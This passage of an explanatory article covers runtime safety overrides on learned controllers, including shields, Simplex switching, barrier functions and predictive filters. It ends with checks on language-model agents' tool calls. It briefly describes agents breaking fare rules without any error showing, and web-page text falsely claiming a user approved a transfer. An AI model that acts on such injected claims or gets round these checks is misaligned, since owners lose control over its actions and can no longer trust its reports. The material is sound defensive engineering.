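# Runtime safety overrides on learned policies, and how they differ from constraints imposed in training

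## What it means to override a learned policy

When a machine-learned controller chooses an action that breaks a rule people wrote in advance, a runtime safety override replaces that action with another while the system is running. The override does not change the controller itself. The usual alternative is to build the rule into the controller during training, so that it chooses different actions. Designers of robots, industrial plant and software agents use both methods, often on the same system.

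An early industrial example comes from Google's data centres, where in 2018 a learned controller that had previously only advised staff began running the cooling directly at several sites. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the process. Every five minutes, the cloud-based controller took in readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and the controller picked the combination with the lowest predicted consumption that also satisfied the data-centre operators' safety constraints. It then sent the settings to the building, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Google kept the controller inside a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and still reported average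 savings of about 30 percent.

Gamble and Gao don't say what the local system did with a single recommendation that failed its check. They do describe an automatic switch to a "neutral state" if the controller violated the safety constraints, and a return to the site's ordinary rules and heuristics whenever the operators chose to leave AI mode.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports on a follow-up project with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. It ran live trials at two sites, a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The building management system ran its own safety checks on each action and could modify the action before passing it to the equipment. If the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or failed to produce any action, control went back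 to the plant's hand-written program. Either company could also switch the learned controller off, and Trane then had to flip a switch to bring it back. The learned controller used about 9 and 13 percent less energy at the two sites than the hand-written program, and kept within its constraints at a comparable rate.

It is unclear whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods behind most of the research on overrides. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to forecast the results of possible settings. However, Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the data-centre one, which is some evidence that the 2018 system used it too. The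 label matters little here, because a learned component chose the settings and a separate component could stop them.

### Policies, rewards and training

The trials with Trane also illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is what the controller observes at a given moment, which in this case is 50 numbers, including temperatures, water flow rates and whether each machine is on. An *action* is a set of 12 settings, such as a target water temperature for a chiller (between 40 and 52°F) or the number of cooling towers to run (one to three). The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy that the plant consumed in five minutes, so less energy meant more reward.

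A *policy*, written π, is a mapping from states to actions. In a learned policy, an algorithm uses data to set the parameters, the numbers that determine this mapping, instead of a programmer choosing them. A policy can be a procedure with several steps as well as a single neural network that outputs an action. In the Trane trials, the policy was the whole procedure of generating up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step, using neural networks to predict the consequences of each, discarding some and selecting one of the rest.

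A *Markov decision process* puts these pieces into one mathematical object. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. Real sensor readings rarely meet that condition exactly, as Luo and colleagues concede of their own. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

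E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise this return. *Deployment* is the use of the policy on the real task. In the simplest case, the parameters stop changing when deployment begins. In the cooling trials they kept changing, because the engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data up to that day.

### The override as a function

Let *s* be the current state and let π have parameters θ. The policy produces a proposed action *u* = π(*s*). A runtime check then computes the action that the system will carry out:

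executed action = check(*s*, *u*)

If the proposal breaks no rule, the check returns *u* unchanged. An override occurs at any step where the executed action differs from *u*. Blocking counts as an override because the executed action is then "do nothing". The *fallback* is whatever takes over after a rejection, whether a single safe action or a simple controller. In the buildings, the fallback was the hand-written program.

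θ is the same before and after the check runs. Take the check away, and in the same state the policy will propose exactly what it proposed before. A policy that continues to train on the record of what happened may of course change afterwards, but then the learning algorithm has changed it.

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods in robotics, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) define a filter as a function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns an action. In their account, an ideal filter changes a proposed action only when it would take the system out of the set of states from which safety is still achievable. They also describe the same arrangement as an unrestricted policy acting on a modified system in which the failures cannot happen. This is why engineers can in principle design the policy without regard to safety and the filter without regard to the task.

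The component's name varies by field. Control engineers tend to call it a "safety filter", reinforcement-learning researchers a "shield", aerospace engineers "run time assurance", and developers of language-model agents a "gate" or "guardrail".

### Where a rule can enter

Suppose a chiller's temperature setting must not go above 42°F, the example Luo and colleagues give of a simple constraint on actions. This rule can be imposed in several places.

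The designer can put the rule into the reward, by subtracting a penalty each time the policy picks a higher setting, or into the training data, by choosing examples in which the setting stays low. How well the policy keeps to the rule depends on the size of the penalty and on how the training went. Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid penalties for their constraints on future sensor readings, because they found it very hard to get anyone to specify the right values. A second method leaves the reward unchanged and maximises it subject to a limit on the expected number of breaches. Both methods work by changing the policy's parameters, θ, and neither checks individual actions before they are used.

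The rule can also restrict the list of actions from which the policy chooses, so that the policy cannot choose 43°F. Or it can check each proposed action before execution, and either replace 43 with 42 or hand control to the fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the word "shield" for both arrangements. Under the definition above, only the check can override the policy, because a restricted list prevents the policy from proposing the forbidden action in the first place.

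For a policy that scores every option and takes the best, removing the top option before selection gives the same result as rejecting it afterward and asking for the next. In practice, removing options beforehand requires a selection step that accepts a restricted list, while a check on the output can treat the policy as a black box. The Trane buildings used both methods. The learned controller generated only candidates that satisfied its 59 constraints on actions, and the building's own system then checked the actions it received.

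Where a rule is applied also affects how much must be redone when it changes. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Follow the STARs* that if the rule was built into training, the designer has to compute a new policy, while if a shield was applied at deployment, which they call "post-shielding", the designer can often recompute only the shield. This advantage shrinks when the shield is active during learning, which they call "pre-shielding", because the policy has learned to act with the shield in place.

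Someone has to write the rule wherever it is placed, and this proved difficult in the cooling project. The facility managers could recognize when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every constraint in advance. Some of the constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action at certain steps. At other times, the engineers found that the hand-written program was taking actions that the constraints forbade the learned controller to take, so they relaxed the constraints.

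### Hard cases

A motor's *torque limit* is usually not an override. If a robot's motor can deliver at most 40 newton-metres and the policy commands 60, the arm gets 40, but no component has compared the command with a rule. Hsu and colleagues include limits of this kind in the definition of the available actions, as part of the physical description of the robot. If the motor could deliver 60 but a software clamp cuts the command to 40 because people work nearby, the clamp has overridden the policy.

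Emergency braking on a human driver has the structure of an override, because a component monitors what the driver is doing and applies the brakes when a collision is close. But there is no learned policy, since no engineer trained the driver's parameters or can hold them fixed. The engineering is still much the same. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the example of a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the push of a button. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, and the whole system still has to be safe whatever the patient does. If a learned policy drives the car, the same automatic brakes are an override in the full sense. When a Google operator takes the cooling system out of AI mode, a person is overriding a learned policy. That is an override in ordinary English, but it falls outside the narrower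 term because it rests on a person's judgement and not on a rule that a program applies to every proposal.

A *learned classifier used as the check* is the most contestable of these cases. For example, a neural network might score each proposed action for danger, and a program might block any action that scores above a threshold. The check's position makes this an override, because the executed action differs from the proposed one and the policy's parameters do not change. But people wrote only the threshold, and the score comes from training, so the check can fail in the same ways as other learned systems. Hsu and colleagues accept such components as safety filters but warn that they carry no guarantees by default. A probabilistic guarantee is available if training and deployment conditions come from the same distribution, which is a strong assumption. It seems best to call this an override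 by a learned check and not to apply to it any claim that depends on the check being a fixed rule.

Many real systems are mixed in this way. The Trane controller had 24 constraints on future sensor readings, such as keeping a certain temperature at or below 45°F. People set the limits, but a learned model had to predict whether an action would breach them. The controller added a margin for the model's uncertainty, and Luo and colleagues claim only that it respects these constraints if the predictions are correct. This filtering happened inside the controller, before it sent anything, so it belongs with the restricted list. A check placed afterwards would depend on a learned prediction in the same way.

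A language model's own refusal is not an override. Its trained parameters produce the refusal, so the proposal and the executed action are the same. If rewording the request gets a different answer, no second component blocks that answer. A separate program that reads the model's answer and withholds it would be an override, even if the user saw an identical message.

*A written instruction in a prompt* is easier to mistake for an override, because the developer can add it to a deployed model without changing θ. But an instruction such as "never delete files" is part of the model's input, so it changes π(*s*) only by changing *s*. If the model issues a deletion command anyway, the command runs. The instruction therefore adds a rule at runtime, on the input side, without enforcing it. To turn it into an override, the developer needs a program that inspects each command and blocks deletions.

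### Origins

The idea of supervising a system as it runs is older than learned policies. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control for systems that change through discrete events, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. A supervisor follows the sequence of events and disables some of the events it can prevent, so that the sequence stays within a permitted set. Because it forbids events without substituting others, it is closer to restricting a policy to a list of allowed actions than to overriding the policy's choice. Anand and colleagues trace shielding to the formal supervision of control software and to computer science research on monitoring programs as they run.

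Substitution is central to the Simplex architecture, which keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complicated one. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, present it as a technology from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for changing control software safely while the system is running. The danger they addressed was a faulty upgrade, not a learned policy. Lui Sha, one of the architecture's developers, set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller.

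Sha later explained the reasoning with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast one if it can only rearrange the items and a short routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. Checking the result is much easier than verifying whatever produced it, whether a program or a person. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate main flight controller and a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one is stable.

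The term "shield" came from research on formal verification, where Roderick Bloem and others had proposed automatically generating a component from a written specification and attaching it to a system to enforce safety properties at run time. Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, brought it to reinforcement learning in 2017. Because a learner may try bad actions as it explores, they wanted the specification to hold during training as well as afterwards, however slowly the learning went. Their shield requires no knowledge of the learning algorithm's internals, but it requires a simplified model of the environment that allows for everything the real environment might do. The guarantee depends on how well the model does this.

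## How a check looks ahead and chooses a substitute action

A runtime check that looks only for immediate failures will allow actions that make a later failure unavoidable. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 14 m away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and a learned policy chooses a new acceleration every 0.5 s. If the policy proposes to speed up at 2 m/s², the car would be 8.75 m from the wall after half a second, travelling at 11 m/s. A check of only that next position would allow the action, because the car has not hit anything. But a car braking at 5 m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 12.1 m at 11 m/s. Even if the car braked as hard as it could from then on, it would hit the wall about a second later at nearly 6 m/s.

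Looking further ahead does not solve this by itself. Designers often have the check simulate the policy's course for a fixed time and hand control to a safety controller if the simulation ends in failure. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state example in which this method fails. The policy's move leads to a state that is not itself a failure, but from which every controller fails on the next step. A two-step simulation would catch that but miss a path with one more such state. The car has the same problem at higher speeds. At a steady 10 m/s, a simulation of the next 1.5 s detects the wall when the car is between 10 and 15 m from it, and the car needs 10 m to stop. At 30 m/s, the simulation detects the wall at between 30 and 45 m, but the car needs 90 m to stop.

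### The safe set

The check therefore has to test whether the system could still avoid failure from the next state. The *safe set* is the set of states from which some sequence of available actions avoids failure forever. Hsu and colleagues call this the maximal safe set, because designers often work with a smaller set inside it. Any such set is useful because it contains no failures and some controller can keep the system inside it indefinitely. The check only has to test whether the next state is in the set, because if it is, some action will keep the system there, and the same will be true at every later step.

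For the car, with distance d and speed v, the safe set contains the states where d − v²/10 is zero or more. This quantity is the car's margin, the number of metres left between it and the wall after a full stop. At the moment the margin is 14 − 10 = 4 m. Four possible accelerations have these results:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance left after 0.5 s (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Next state in the safe set? |
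|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 8.75 | 12.1 | no |
| 0 | 9.00 | 10.0 | no |
| −2 | 9.25 | 8.1 | yes |
| −5 | 9.63 | 5.6 | yes |

The *least restrictive* check is the ideal filter described earlier, which overrides only proposals that lead out of the maximal safe set. Here it blocks +2 and 0 and passes the others. Hsu and colleagues show that this check lets the policy reach the best performance compatible with safety. They also show that nobody can compute it in reasonable time for most robots of practical interest.

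Designers settle for a smaller safe set, and finding one is easy if its size doesn't matter. A robot standing still in an empty room is in a safe set and can stay there by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway.

The size of the set depends largely on the fallback. Miller and colleagues define a *recoverable set* as a set that contains no failures and that a particular safety controller never leaves. If the car's safety controller braked at only 3 m/s², it would need 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. The car at 14 m would be outside that controller's recoverable set, although harder braking could still stop it in time. A check built around the weaker controller would have to step in sooner.

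### Replacement, projection and masking

When a check rejects an action, the system still needs another one to take. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into replacement, projection and masking. All of them rely on a safety function φ(s, u), which equals 1 if the check can verify that action u is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject an action that is safe (a *false block*), but it must never accept an unsafe one (a *miss*).

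*Replacement* discards the proposal and executes an action that need not resemble it:

executed action = u if φ(s, u) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

Here ψ is a rule that gives a safe action for each state. It can be a simple controller, such as full braking, which slows the car at 5 m/s² and, if continued, stops it 4 m from the wall. Alternatively, ψ can pick at random from all the actions that the check has verified, which for this car are braking rates between about 0.91 and 5 m/s². With the simple controller, the check does not have to compute the whole set of safe actions, which it may not have time to do.

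*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal. If a is the acceleration, the car's distance after one step is 9 − 0.125a and its speed is 10 + 0.5a. The limit is where the remaining distance equals the stopping distance:

9 − 0.125a = (10 + 0.5a)² / 10

The relevant solution is about −0.91 m/s², so the car brakes lightly instead of accelerating. This is the smallest change that keeps the car in the safe set, but it leaves almost no margin. If the car brakes at exactly 0.91 m/s² for half a second and then as hard as it can, it stops 3 mm from the wall. Projection also needs a way to measure the distance between two actions, which is obvious for accelerations but may not exist for unrelated commands.

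*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy's only options are −5, −2, 0 and +2, the mask removes 0 and +2. The policy might then choose −2, which keeps a margin of 1.15 m. Masking is the restricted list described earlier, so it is not strictly an override.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. All of them kept the system safe. Replacement is the crudest method, but it gave the best results on average across five learning algorithms. The policies were trained with the checks in place, which affects what they learn, so the ranking may not hold for a check added after training.

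### Simplex switching

The Simplex architecture is the simplest form of replacement, with the trusted controller as the fallback. Its inputs are the current state, the trusted controller and a description of that controller's recoverable set. At each step, the switching logic predicts the state that the complicated controller's action would lead to. The action goes ahead if that state is in the recoverable set; otherwise, the trusted controller acts.

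Miller and colleagues prove by induction that this is safe. The system starts in the recoverable set, which contains no failures. The logic lets the complicated controller act only after confirming that the next state is in the set, and when the trusted controller acts, the next state is in the set by definition. The system therefore never leaves the set and never fails. The proof doesn't depend on how the complicated controller works, so that controller can be a neural network of any size.

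The check needs little computation while the system runs. For the car, it makes one prediction and one comparison with v²/10. Finding the recoverable set beforehand takes more work. Engineers usually work backwards from the unsafe states using a model of the system, which can be hard for realistic dynamics.

### Shields computed by solving a game

A shield can enforce rules that depend on more than the present state. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while its valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

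A program takes this rule, written in a formal logic, and a rough model of the tank. It translates each into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, and combines them into a two-player game. One player, the environment, chooses how much water flows within the stated limits, and the other, the controller, chooses the valve position. The game has 602 states, each recording the water level and how long the valve has to stay where it is.

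The program then finds the *winning region*, the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that don't violate the rule and removes those from which the environment can force a violation on the next move. It then removes those from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this step until no more states can be removed.

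For the car, the procedure works backwards from the wall. The first round removes the state 0.25 m from the wall at 6 m/s, because even under full braking the car would hit the wall within half a second. The second round removes 3.88 m at 8.5 m/s, because full braking leads to the state removed in the first round. The third round removes 8.75 m at 11 m/s, the state the car would reach by accelerating at 2 m/s².

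While the system is running, the shield looks up the current state and allows the proposed action if it leads to the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action fixed in advance or, if the policy supplies a ranked list of actions, the first safe action on that list. The tank's shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank is not about to overflow at that level, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while none flowed out.

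Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule for any policy in any environment that the model covers, and that a shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. They report computation times only for small examples, in which each shield took two seconds or less to compute. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state and the action.

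Control engineers solve the same game for continuous quantities such as position and speed, under the name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They compute a value V for each state:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

The function g measures how far the state is from failure. V is then the lowest value g will reach under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances, and the maximal safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. For the car, if g is the distance to the wall, V is the margin, d − v²/10. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables, far fewer than a walking robot has.

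### Control barrier functions

Switching between the policy's action and the substitute can make the car's motion jerky. Suppose the policy proposes +2 at every step and the check substitutes full braking whenever accelerating would be unsafe. The car brakes hard for two steps, accelerates for one because the lower speed has made that safe again, and then brakes hard until it stops 15 cm from the wall. Hsu and colleagues describe this chatter as a known drawback of least restrictive checks near the edge of the safe set.

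A *control barrier function* allows a smoother intervention. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½(u − proposed action)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The designer chooses the constant k, which limits how quickly the system may use up its margin. For the car, the margin h can be d − v²/10, which changes at a rate of −v − (v/5)a. At 10 m/s with a margin of 4 m, the condition becomes −10 − 2a ≥ −4k, so a can be at most 2k − 5. With k = 1 per second, the filter changes the proposed +2 m/s² to −3 m/s². A larger k allows gentler braking now but requires harder braking later. Because the car acts only every half second, k has to stay below 2, and near that value the filter's output is close to the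 −0.91 m/s² that projection gives. If the car is holding 10 m/s, the filter with k = 1 starts to slow it 20 m from the wall, while the least restrictive check can wait until 15 m.

The optimisation takes h, the proposed action and a model of the dynamics as inputs. If the action enters the model linearly, as acceleration does here, the optimisation is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve efficiently at every step. The system is guaranteed to stay in the set that h describes as long as h is valid, meaning that at every point in the set some available action satisfies the condition.

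It is often hard to find a valid h. For the car, the distance d alone doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't include the acceleration. With k = 1, the condition at 14 m is −10 ≥ −14, which is true for every acceleration, including +2. Once the car is closer than 10 m at that speed, the condition is false for every acceleration, including full braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of three related designs, notes more generally that a geometric constraint may leave the controller no action that prevents a later violation. Engineers have derived barrier functions by hand, searched for them with optimisation programs and trained them from demonstrations, but according to Hsu and colleagues these methods tend to work only for restricted classes of system and scale poorly.

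### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids most of this preparation by simulating the fallback at every step. The basic version, known as model predictive shielding, needs a model, a fallback and a small set of known safe states, such as those in which the car is at rest. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then the fallback. If the simulated path avoids failure and ends in a known safe state, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback.

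For the proposed +2, the simulated car is 8.75 m, 3.88 m and 0.25 m from the wall after successive steps and then hits it, so the filter brakes. For −2, the simulated car stops 1.15 m short of the wall, so the filter passes the action. These simulations test whether the fallback would still work, whereas the ones that fail in the three-state example only follow the policy's course.

The filter passes an action only after confirming that the fallback will work from the next state, so it has a verified manoeuvre ready if it rejects the next proposal. If the simulation is too short, the filter can block safe actions. For example, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² for one step and then brakes fully takes 2.3 s to stop. A 2 s simulation would end before the car stopped, so the filter would reject the first step even though it is safe.

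*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) develops a more elaborate kind of filter for systems with uncertain dynamics. This filter searches for a plan instead of simulating a fixed fallback. It considers action sequences that avoid failure and end in the known safe states, and chooses the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. For the car, this again gives −0.91. If the search finds no plan, the filter continues with the last plan it found. To allow for errors in the model, it tightens the limits so that the real path has a chosen probability of staying inside a tube that widens around the predicted path.

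These methods do their computation while the system is running. Simulating a fixed fallback is feasible for systems with far too many dimensions for reachability, but optimising over whole plans can be slow when the system or its constraints are complicated. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that a filter based on such an optimisation can also fail after minor departures from the model, putting the system at risk. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it treats the limits as soft, to steer the system back towards the states where the original filter works.

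Judging every action by the fallback, which *Backup-Based Safety Filters* calls "safety evaluation on backup", can block safe actions even when the model is perfect. Suppose the policy would steer the car through a gap beside the wall. A filter whose only fallback is braking in a straight line will stop the car, although the policy would have got through. In an extreme case from Miller and colleagues, the untrusted controller could move back and forth between two states forever without failing. The safety controller would fail from one of those states, so a check based on the safety controller's recoverable set never lets the untrusted controller act.

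### Online and probabilistic shields

Könighofer and colleagues run the shield's analysis while the system is operating instead of at the design stage, and accept a limited risk instead of requiring certainty. They test this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake can turn only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield builds a small model of what could happen up to a fixed number of steps beyond the next crossing, with probabilities for the opponent's choices. For each available turn, it then computes the lowest collision risk the snake could achieve.

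In 200 measurements with a horizon of 17 steps, the computation never took more than a second. At 20 steps it still averaged under a second, but the worst case took about three seconds. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute in advance, with a horizon of only 10 steps.

The designer also has to decide how much risk to accept. With a fixed limit, such as 1 percent, every action may exceed the limit in some states, and the shield then allows only the safest one. A relative limit, such as twice the lowest available risk, avoids this problem because at least one action always passes.

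Relaxing the requirements weakens the guarantee. The risk estimate covers only the chosen horizon, so the snake can still arrive at a crossing where every turn is dangerous. The computing time also has no upper limit, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the system can wait for an answer. The car cannot wait, because if it holds its speed for another half-second while the check is still computing, it can no longer stop in time.

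Other shields stay exact but adapt while running. Anand and colleagues' shields can account for a new wall on a robot's map or a failed actuator without retraining the policy.

### What the guarantees assume

Hsu and colleagues prove a general theorem from which they derive the guarantees of reachability, barrier and predictive filters. If the fallback passes the check's own test at the start, the system stays safe for ever, however bad the policy's proposals are. The fallback may never have to act, but the filter must always keep it available. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about everything other than the policy.

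One is a *safe start*. If someone switches the check on when the car is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, no substitute action will prevent a crash.

The fallback also has to work as described. If a wet road reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 10 m to 12.5 m. A designer who expects wet roads can treat the loss of grip as a disturbance and compute the safe set for the worst case. The guarantee then holds only for disturbances within the assumed bounds. Some designers instead assume a probability distribution for the disturbance and accept a small chance of failure. Hsu and colleagues consider this suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for self-driving cars, where rare events are often the dangerous ones.

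All these methods, like the shields described earlier, need a *conservative model*, one that includes everything the real system might do. In the water-tank game, any behaviour that the model excludes counts as a win for the controller, so the proof does not cover a leak that the designers never imagined. When engineers learn the model from data, they also have to estimate its error. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that one standard method, Bayesian linear regression, gives overconfident bounds if the engineer has chosen the wrong form of equation.

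Often no model could support an absolute guarantee of safety, because other drivers can hit even a parked car. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers commonly weaken the rule to "legal" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation.

The check also needs correct state estimates. Suppose the car's sensor reports 14 m when the wall is really 12 m away. The check's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong distance and allows the same actions as before. If it replaces the proposal with full braking, the car stops 2 m from the wall. If it masks the unsafe options and the policy picks −2, the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s, even with full braking from the next step. If it projects the proposal to −0.91, the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s with the same braking. Projection interferes least with the policy, but it is the most sensitive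 to the error because it leaves no margin.

A designer who knows that the sensor can be wrong by 2 m can subtract 2 m from every reading. At a reading of 14 m, the check then requires braking of at least 2.85 m/s². It therefore blocks a proposed acceleration of −2 m/s², which is a false block whenever the sensor was right. More generally, a check can track every state consistent with the sensor readings and pass only actions that are safe in all of them. Hsu and colleagues apply this method to a robot in an unmapped building, where the filter passes an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop within space that its sensors have already shown to be free.

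### A simulated aircraft

In 2023, Miller and colleagues tested several checks on a simulated aircraft following a leader among buildings and other obstacles. The untrusted controller tried to stay behind and slightly below the leader. The safety controller aimed for a point directly behind the leader and did not accelerate to catch up. Both controllers were hand-written control laws. The learned component was one of the checks, a neural network with about 645,000 parameters that decided at each step which controller should fly.

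The other two checks simulated the untrusted controller's course and switched to the safety controller if that course reached an unsafe state. One ran ordinary simulations, and the other computed a set containing all the positions the aircraft might reach. Miller and colleagues tried the three checks on this task and on simpler ones with ground vehicles, each from three different starting conditions. The simulating checks often allowed violations because, as in the car example, they switched too late for the safety controller to recover. There were no violations with the learned check, and it often let the untrusted controller act over 50 percent more, although the check based on reachable positions allowed it more time in two of the scenarios.

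The learned check came from reinforcement learning with a very large penalty for unsafe states. Miller and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough, the best switching policy is safe whenever a safe one exists. Training a network is not guaranteed to find that policy, so the evidence that this check is safe comes from the simulations. A Simplex switch with a correctly computed recoverable set would have a stronger claim to safety.

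## Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model produces text, so it can move money or delete a file only through other software. Developers give the model a list of tools, such as a payment service or a booking database. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, which gives the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. A surrounding program, the *harness*, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The model is the policy, the text it has read so far is the state, and the tool call is the proposed action. Since every call passes through the harness, a developer can put a runtime check there.

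Many developers instead put the organisation's rules in the prompt and trust the model to follow them, while the tools carry out any correctly formatted call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the results on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the airline's agent. The benchmark's cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the fare rules forbid it. When a small model acted as the agent, 78 percent of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error, so those tasks would have seemed successful to an operator reading the transcript.

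Research on checks for these agents is recent, and all the experiments below come from preprints. A workshop at the KDD 2026 data-mining conference has accepted Reddy and colleagues' paper.

### One call through the check

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight, and the model calls the cancellation tool with the booking number. Before running the tool, the harness passes the call to the check, which looks up the booking in the airline's database. The check reads the fare class, the time of booking, the insurance status and whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip, then applies the cancellation rule.

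The check takes these facts from the database because the model's account of them may be wrong. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs across several models and settings with the check in place, but in at most one run out of 16 without it.

The check in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's statements. If text on a web page leads the model to conclude that "the user has approved this transfer", the check still has no record of an approval. Each approval covers only one change, so the agent has to ask again before making another, even if the first attempt failed.

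The check can then allow the call, block it, rewrite its arguments or refer it to a person. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with similar outcomes, except that it returns a faulty plan to the model for revision instead of rewriting it. The system blocks a plan with two critical violations. For a plan with only one, it uses a small statistical model to estimate the risk, then either blocks the plan or asks the user. On 128 synthetic test cases, the system chose the intended outcome 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rules alone, although both were equally good at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. Its median decision time was 0.2 milliseconds.

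When the check blocks a call, the harness usually sends the model an error message in place of the tool's result. The message can include the rule that the call broke, and the model can use the message to propose something else. The override therefore becomes part of the next state. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement they measured may come from these explanations rather than the blocking.

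The designer also has to decide what happens when the check fails. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if the checking code crashes, which avoids blocking acceptable calls but may let through one that should have been blocked. In Yu and colleagues' system, if the relevant fact is missing, a rule that requires a condition blocks the call, while a rule that forbids something lets it through. They therefore prefer to write approval rules as requirements.

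### A daily limit on transfers

Suppose an agent can send money, and its owner wants to limit transfers to any one recipient to 500 a day. The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
check_transfer(call, ledger, today):
    if call.tool is not "send_money":
        return ALLOW
    if call.amount <= 0:
        return BLOCK("The amount must be positive.")

    sent = total of all transfers in ledger
           to call.recipient, dated today, that did not fail
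    room = 500 - sent

    if call.amount <= room:
        return ALLOW
    return BLOCK("Daily limit: " + room + " left for this recipient.")
```

To make the check rewrite excessive amounts, the designer would replace the last line with an instruction to change the amount to `room`, or to block the call if `room` is zero. If the agent asks to send 300, then 150, then 100 to the same recipient on one day, the two versions give these results:

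| Request | Already sent | Room left | Blocking version | Rewriting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 500 | sends 300 | sends 300 |
| 150 | 300 | 200 | sends 150 | sends 150 |
| 100 | 450 | 50 | sends nothing; total stays at 450 | sends 50; total reaches 500 |

After the block, the agent can choose to send the 50 still allowed today, wait until tomorrow to send the full 100, or ask its owner. A harness that rewrites the call sends 50 without giving the agent that choice. This is projection again, and the closest permitted amount may not be useful. If the 100 was for an invoice, the rewritten call pays only half of it, which neither the agent nor its owner requested. The harness also has to report the amount it sent, or the model may tell the owner that the whole invoice has been paid.

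Rewriting is even harder to justify for other arguments, such as the recipient, because a forbidden recipient has no sensible "nearest" alternative. The systems in the experiments below block a call or send it back, and leave any revision to the model. The designer could also have the request for 100 referred to a person. The harness must then record the person's approval itself, because the model's output could falsely report one.

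Even this short rule depends on details it doesn't specify. If the model emits two calls for 150 after the first 300, and the harness checks both before recording either, each appears to fit within the remaining 200, so both pass and the total reaches 600. The harness therefore has to check and record transfers one at a time. The rule also identifies recipients by their entries in the ledger, so someone with two accounts could receive 1,000.

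### How this differs from physical control

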